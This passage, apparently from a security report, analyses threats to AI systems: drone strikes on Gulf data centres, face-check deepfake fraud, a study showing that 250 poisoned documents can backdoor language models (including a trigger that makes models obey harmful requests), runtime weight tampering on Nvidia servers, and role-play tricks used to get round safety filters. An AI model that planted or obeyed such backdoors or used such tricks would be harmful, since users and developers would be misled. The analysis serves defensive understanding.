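Amazon can easily afford such a loss. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, gives AWS's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 as $42.2 billion, so $150 million is about eight hours' revenue. Others may suffer much more, such as a local bank that cannot process payments, a small company that has lost its only copy of its records, or a Gulf government that has staked its economic future on data centres.

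Soliman concludes from the interception figures that defending AI data centres is "eminently feasible". They are less reassuring for a building that cannot move. Data centres depend on exposed cooling equipment and generators, and Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, who said that knocking out some of the chillers can take one fully offline. If each drone has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the odds are:

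| Drones sent at one site | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

Air defences built specifically for a data centre might do better than this, and a drone that gets through may still hit nothing important. But Iran launched thousands of drones, so it could have sent 50 at a single site.

A very large site makes such an attack more attractive. At Soliman's figure of $30–50 billion per gigawatt, the UAE's five-gigawatt campus would contain buildings and equipment worth $150–250 billion. Suppose, as a simplification, that one successful drone can shut down a site of any size. An attacker with 20 drones would then have a 64% chance of stopping all five gigawatts. If the UAE split the computing equally among five sites, the attacker could send all 20 drones at one site and have the same 64% chance of stopping a fifth of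 the computing. Sending four drones at each site would have less than a one-in-4,000 chance of stopping all of it.

Dispersal has drawbacks, though. Five sites need five sets of air defences. According to KultureGeek's *Les Émirats vont disperser et fortifier leur mégaprojet de data centers IA*, they also need more high-speed connections, and chips in different places are harder to use as one supercomputer. That difficulty matters most for training large models, when many chips must constantly exchange results, and less for answering users' questions, the business Soliman thinks the Gulf's location suits best.

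Spreading sites around one small country leaves all of them within reach of the same enemy. Amazon had already separated its zones in the UAE, and it still lost two in less than a day. Customers recovered best if they had copies of their data in another region, preferably one outside the Gulf.

Copying data abroad does not replace lost computing power. A company can store a second copy of its records or its model's weights fairly cheaply, but it needs other chips to run the model. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced AI models. If an attack shut the site down, those users would need up to a gigawatt of spare computing elsewhere. Justin Copie, whose company is an AWS partner, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce such capacity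 already is.

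## Attacks on the model itself: fraud in the field and sabotage in the laboratory

Most of the attackers described so far stole credentials, copied an AI model's answers or damaged the buildings that housed it, but did nothing to the model itself. Criminals have also deceived trained models for money. But most known examples of sabotage, in which somebody changes a model so that it misbehaves, come from researchers.

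### Getting past a face check

The Shanghai government's tax office used face recognition to verify users of its tax system. AVID (2023), a public database of flaws in AI systems, records that two people got past this check in a scheme that began in 2018 and fraudulently collected $77 million. They set up a shell company, a business that exists only on paper, and used the tax system to send invoices to its supposed clients. The fraud was discovered in 2021, and MITRE ATLAS lists it as a case study.

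A face check of this kind compares the face with a stored photograph and tries to confirm that the camera is filming a living person. The fraudsters created a video of the victim's face and used software to feed it to the tax system as if it were coming live from a phone's camera. The system accepted the video and let them act as the victim.

AVID classifies this as an "adversarial example", a term that usually means an input with small, carefully calculated changes, like the pattern on the plastic turtle that a model classified as a rifle. The Shanghai method was much cruder. The software matched the faces correctly and failed only by accepting the video as live, so the fraud was more like forging a passport. The $77 million may overstate what the pair earned. If it is the total value of the invoices, their profit was probably much smaller, because sellers of false invoices usually charge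 only a small percentage of the invoiced amount.

The weakness remained after the case. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a test by iProov, which sells face checks. Its staff used widely available programs to swap one face for another and feed the result into the kind of remote identity check that banks run on new customers. They passed the check for a living person and completed the process under a false identity. iProov benefits if banks worry about such attacks. Because it ran this one in a test environment, the result does not show how often criminals succeed.

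Successful attacks are hard to count, because a bank that accepts a fake face records it as a genuine customer. Companies that sell face checks can count only the fakes they catch. A low success rate may still be enough for a criminal who can keep trying. If a check stops 99% of fakes and a gang tries 100 stolen identities, the gang has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

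Sabotage through training data would take longer to benefit the attacker but could affect everyone who uses the model. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

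The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). Half of the models, covering all the sizes, got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, so the larger ones were trained on far more ordinary text. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, got about 10 or 40 tokens per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random. Each poisoned document began normally but turned into nonsense after a trigger phrase. The goal was for the models to write nonsense whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

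The researchers measured nonsense by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If each has a probability of 1 in 300, the perplexity is 300, and the text is probably unreadable. The researchers counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

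With 250 documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them were a tiny part of the data:

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed to poison 0.1% of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,000 |
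| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | About 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

The last column is calculated from the share of poisoned data in an earlier experiment. An attacker who believed the share mattered would have prepared 155,000 documents for the largest model, about 600 times as many as were needed.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text. The trigger's rarity probably helps the attack too, because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so training on more of it teaches a model nothing about what should follow.

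The researchers found the same pattern with two other backdoors. In one experiment, they continued training a partly trained model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. In the other, they further trained finished chat models so that a trigger made them obey harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. For one of these models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

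The last backdoor would be the most useful to a criminal or a spy, but planting it requires access to the data for a model's later training, which companies usually keep private. Some of this data comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. Lapsus$ claimed to have breached one such supplier, Mercor, and stolen data, but it did not claim to have altered any.

In its summary of the study, Anthropic calls the backdoors "simple" and the behaviour they trigger "low-stakes". The researchers also say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. The models they trained from scratch never went through the later training that turns a raw model into a safe and helpful chatbot, and earlier studies disagree about whether backdoors survive it. The German backdoor slowly weakened when the researchers continued training on clean text. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far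 fewer than the leading commercial models, so the result may not hold for those.

The researchers also put the poison directly into the training data, while an outsider would need the developer to collect the poisoned pages and not filter them out. If only one page in 100 made it into the data, the attacker would need to publish 25,000 pages. A government could do this without great difficulty, since the Pravda network published about that many articles every two and a half days in 2024.

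A backdoor that makes a model write gibberish would be worth little to most attackers. It works only if the attacker also places the trigger in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Doing so might stop an AI system from processing the page or email, but a thief would gain nothing from that.

### Changing the weights of a running model

An attacker can also wait until training is over and change the weights on the computer that runs the model. In October 2026 Eclypsium, an American hardware security company, demonstrated this on an Nvidia platform. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, one altered model gave a much higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

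The attacker generally needs to be on a network connected to either a data processing unit, which helps to run a data centre, or the small computer that lets staff manage a server remotely. The data centre's operator must also have left certain protections switched off. An attacker who controls the data processing unit can read and change the server's memory, which holds the model's weights while it runs. The change takes less than a minute, and the user sees no sign of it.

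Nvidia said the scenarios contained nothing the industry did not already know, and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said they work only if operators set them up properly. Both may be right, in which case the danger depends on how many data centres have the wrong settings. Neither company said how many do. Two independent specialists who reviewed the findings for CNN found them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other attacks that reach directly into a computer's memory, which supports Nvidia's point that the method is not new.

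Eclypsium thinks China, Russia and the United States could all use this method against a chosen target. Its advantage over poisoning training data is that the attacker can pick the victim without waiting months for a developer to train a new model. But the change probably lasts only until the operator reloads the model from a clean copy. A large provider also runs each model on many servers, so altering the copy on one server would affect only some customers. The method therefore seems best suited to misleading a single organisation that runs its own model, such as a defence ministry.

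An intruder who can change a server's memory can also read it, and may be able to copy the users' questions or the model's weights. Most spies would probably rather read a ministry's secret questions than give it wrong answers.

An earlier demonstration damaged data in an AI chip's memory with less control over the result. iTnews' *Researchers demo AI-crippling GPUHammer attack* describes how a team at the University of Toronto caused electrical interference in the memory of an Nvidia A6000, flipping eight bits, the ones and zeros that make up stored data. In a common 16-bit format, flipping a single bit can turn a model weight of 0.5 into 32,768. Such an error could ruin a model's answers, but the attacker would have trouble using it to produce a specific wrong answer, such as advice to stay at home with chest pain.

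Models that people run on their own machines may be easier to reach. In August 2026 Nvidia fixed a flaw in NemoClaw, its software for running AI agents, after researchers showed that a malicious web page could reach and alter the model behind an agent. According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026), the researchers made the change persistent, and Nvidia rated the flaw's severity 8.1 out of 10. The attack did not require access to a data centre's network, but it worked only against people with a vulnerable version of NemoClaw.

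### Activists who try to spoil training data

Some opponents of AI want to make models worse for everyone. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, tries to feed spoiled data to the web crawlers that AI companies use to collect training pages. SC Media reports that this data includes code with subtle logic errors. Supporters doubt that regulation can control a technology that is already so widely available, and see poisoning as a necessary weapon. According to Futurism, a source told the technology news site The Register that the project's members work for major American AI companies.

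There is no public evidence that Poison Fountain has made any model worse. Research on how little poisoned data a model needs encouraged its supporters, but the 250-document study provides little support for their approach. The study's backdoors relied on a rare trigger, while faulty code is mixed with an enormous amount of working code in the training data. Developers can also run code automatically and discard whatever fails, though subtle errors may pass simple tests.

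The claim that the members work at AI companies comes from a single source with a reason to make the project sound important. If the claim is true, they could do more damage from inside than by publishing bad code on the web, though at much greater risk to themselves.

People easily confuse tampering with a model's training data and tampering with what it finds through search. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that falsely ranked its author first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Developers do not train and release a new model overnight, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through live search.

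### What Google has seen

Google's regular reports on threats to AI are the most useful public record of whether attackers have tried anything similar outside the laboratory. Google wrote in February 2026 that it had not observed "any direct attacks on frontier models" (the most capable models) during 2025 by the state hacking groups or influence operations it tracks. The statement does not cover criminals or groups that Google has not identified, and Google did not count the many attempts to extract its models' abilities as direct attacks.

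Google reported in May that attackers of any kind had not achieved a breakthrough in early 2026 that let them bypass the "core security logic" of frontier models. This does not rule out failed attempts or smaller successes. The same report describes hackers who posed as security experts to coax models into helping them, and malware whose instructions gave the model a harmless role to get round its safety filters. Google does not define core security logic, so it is unclear how much such a trick would have to achieve to count as a breakthrough.

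Google's September report found that state spies and extortion gangs increasingly tried to steal private AI models and research between April and June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. Gangs stole models, prompts, source code and the instruction packages that agents use from technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical and media organisations in North America and Europe. A thief who can copy a model's files may also be able to alter them, so these break-ins suggest that some attackers already have enough access to sabotage models. The article mentions no case in which they did so.

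The threshold in the title of Google's November report, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, refers to attackers' use of autonomous AI agents as tools. According to Help Net Security, Google says that the mechanics of break-ins "remain the same", with stolen credentials and unfixed flaws, but that attackers now work much faster. The closest thing to sabotage in that account is the altered settings file for Claude Code, which did not change the model itself.

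Google is well placed to notice attacks on Gemini and on customers who hire its investigators. It is much less likely to detect poisoned training data at another company or altered weights on a foreign government's server. Its statements are therefore decent evidence that state hackers were not openly attacking Gemini in 2025, but weak evidence about sabotage elsewhere.

### Why is there so little known sabotage?

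Researchers have shown several ways to sabotage a model, and the public record contains few signs that attackers use them. Four explanations are plausible, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers have easier routes | They deceive a model only when it stands between them and what they want, and use the simplest trick that works | Skilled attackers often tamper with models when stealing a password would have served them as well |
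| Sabotage is hard to aim | It appears first in models with a known user, such as an army or a ministry | Attackers often succeed in planting useful backdoors in popular chatbots |
| States are saving it for a crisis | Hackers enter AI companies and data centres but damage nothing until a war starts | Capable states fight a war and leave each other's models alone |
| It has happened unseen | Evidence comes out years later, from leaks, defectors or tests of old models | Thorough inspections of many models find nothing |

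Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues gave an early version of the first explanation in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2022). A gradient shows which small changes to an input will push a model towards a chosen mistake. Many attacks in academic papers calculate gradients, but Apruzzese and colleagues argued that real attackers use simple tactics.

Later cases mostly support them. The Shanghai fraudsters, the Russian soldiers who painted their trucks and the hackers who put forbidden text in malware each needed to get past a model, and none is known to have calculated anything.

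Theft also pays quickly. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that one group went from breaking into a cloud system to stealing credentials in bulk in less than six hours. Help Net Security reports that thieves who hijacked AI accounts ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a day in some cases, and up to $1 million in the worst. Poisoned training data might take a year to reach a finished model and could earn nothing even then. This difference is probably enough to explain why criminals prefer theft.

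A spy can steal a rival's secrets instead of sabotaging its model, but theft is no substitute for sabotage when a government wants the rival's AI to fail in a war. Banerjee and Aarne, who rank states as the most likely saboteurs, had this kind of strategic motive in mind.

Poisoning is hard to aim, which explains some of the states' apparent restraint. A government that poisons public web pages cannot know which developers will collect them, whether the backdoor will survive later training or who will use the model. A trigger limits the damage to people whose text contains it, but the attacker still has to get the trigger into the intended targets' text.

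This explains the lack of successes better than the lack of attempts, because attempts are cheap. Suppose publishing 25,000 poisoned pages costs $10,000 and has a 1% chance of creating a useful backdoor in a popular model. Leaving aside the risk of punishment, the attempt is worth making if the backdoor is worth more than $1 million, which is not much to a large intelligence service. If states have reasoned this way, some have probably tried.

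American officials say Chinese hackers enter infrastructure and wait, which fits the idea that states are saving sabotage for a crisis. But two recent wars provide little support for that idea. Russia and Ukraine have fought for years, and the known attacks on AI in their war involve paint and planted text. In the other war, Iran attacked data centres with drones. Iran may have lacked the skill to do anything subtler, and neither war was between two countries with leading AI companies, so a war between the United States and China could be different.

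Backdoors are also hard to keep for later use, because developers replace their models often and a backdoor in a retired model is useless. A government preparing for a war at an unknown date would do better to keep secret access to the computers that train or run the models, and use something like Eclypsium's method when needed. If so, investigators should expect to find intruders in data centres long before they find poisoned models.

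Sabotage could also have happened without anybody noticing. A good backdoor leaves a model's ordinary behaviour intact, and Souly and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models did about as well on standard tests as unpoisoned ones. Searching for the trigger by trying every possibility is impractical. If it consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000, there are eight million billion possibilities, and a computer that tried a million a second would need about 250 years to test them all. Researchers are working on better ways to find backdoors, but a developer whose tests find nothing still cannot be sure that a model has no backdoor.

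This explanation is hard to disprove, but it becomes less likely the more sabotage it assumes. Suppose each case has an independent 5% chance of coming to light. The chance that all cases stay hidden would be about 60% for ten cases, but less than 1% for a hundred. Nobody knows the real chance of discovery, and for a careful intelligence service it may be well below 5%. The lack of known cases is therefore reasonable evidence against widespread sabotage, but it is only weak evidence on whether a few governments have secretly done it.
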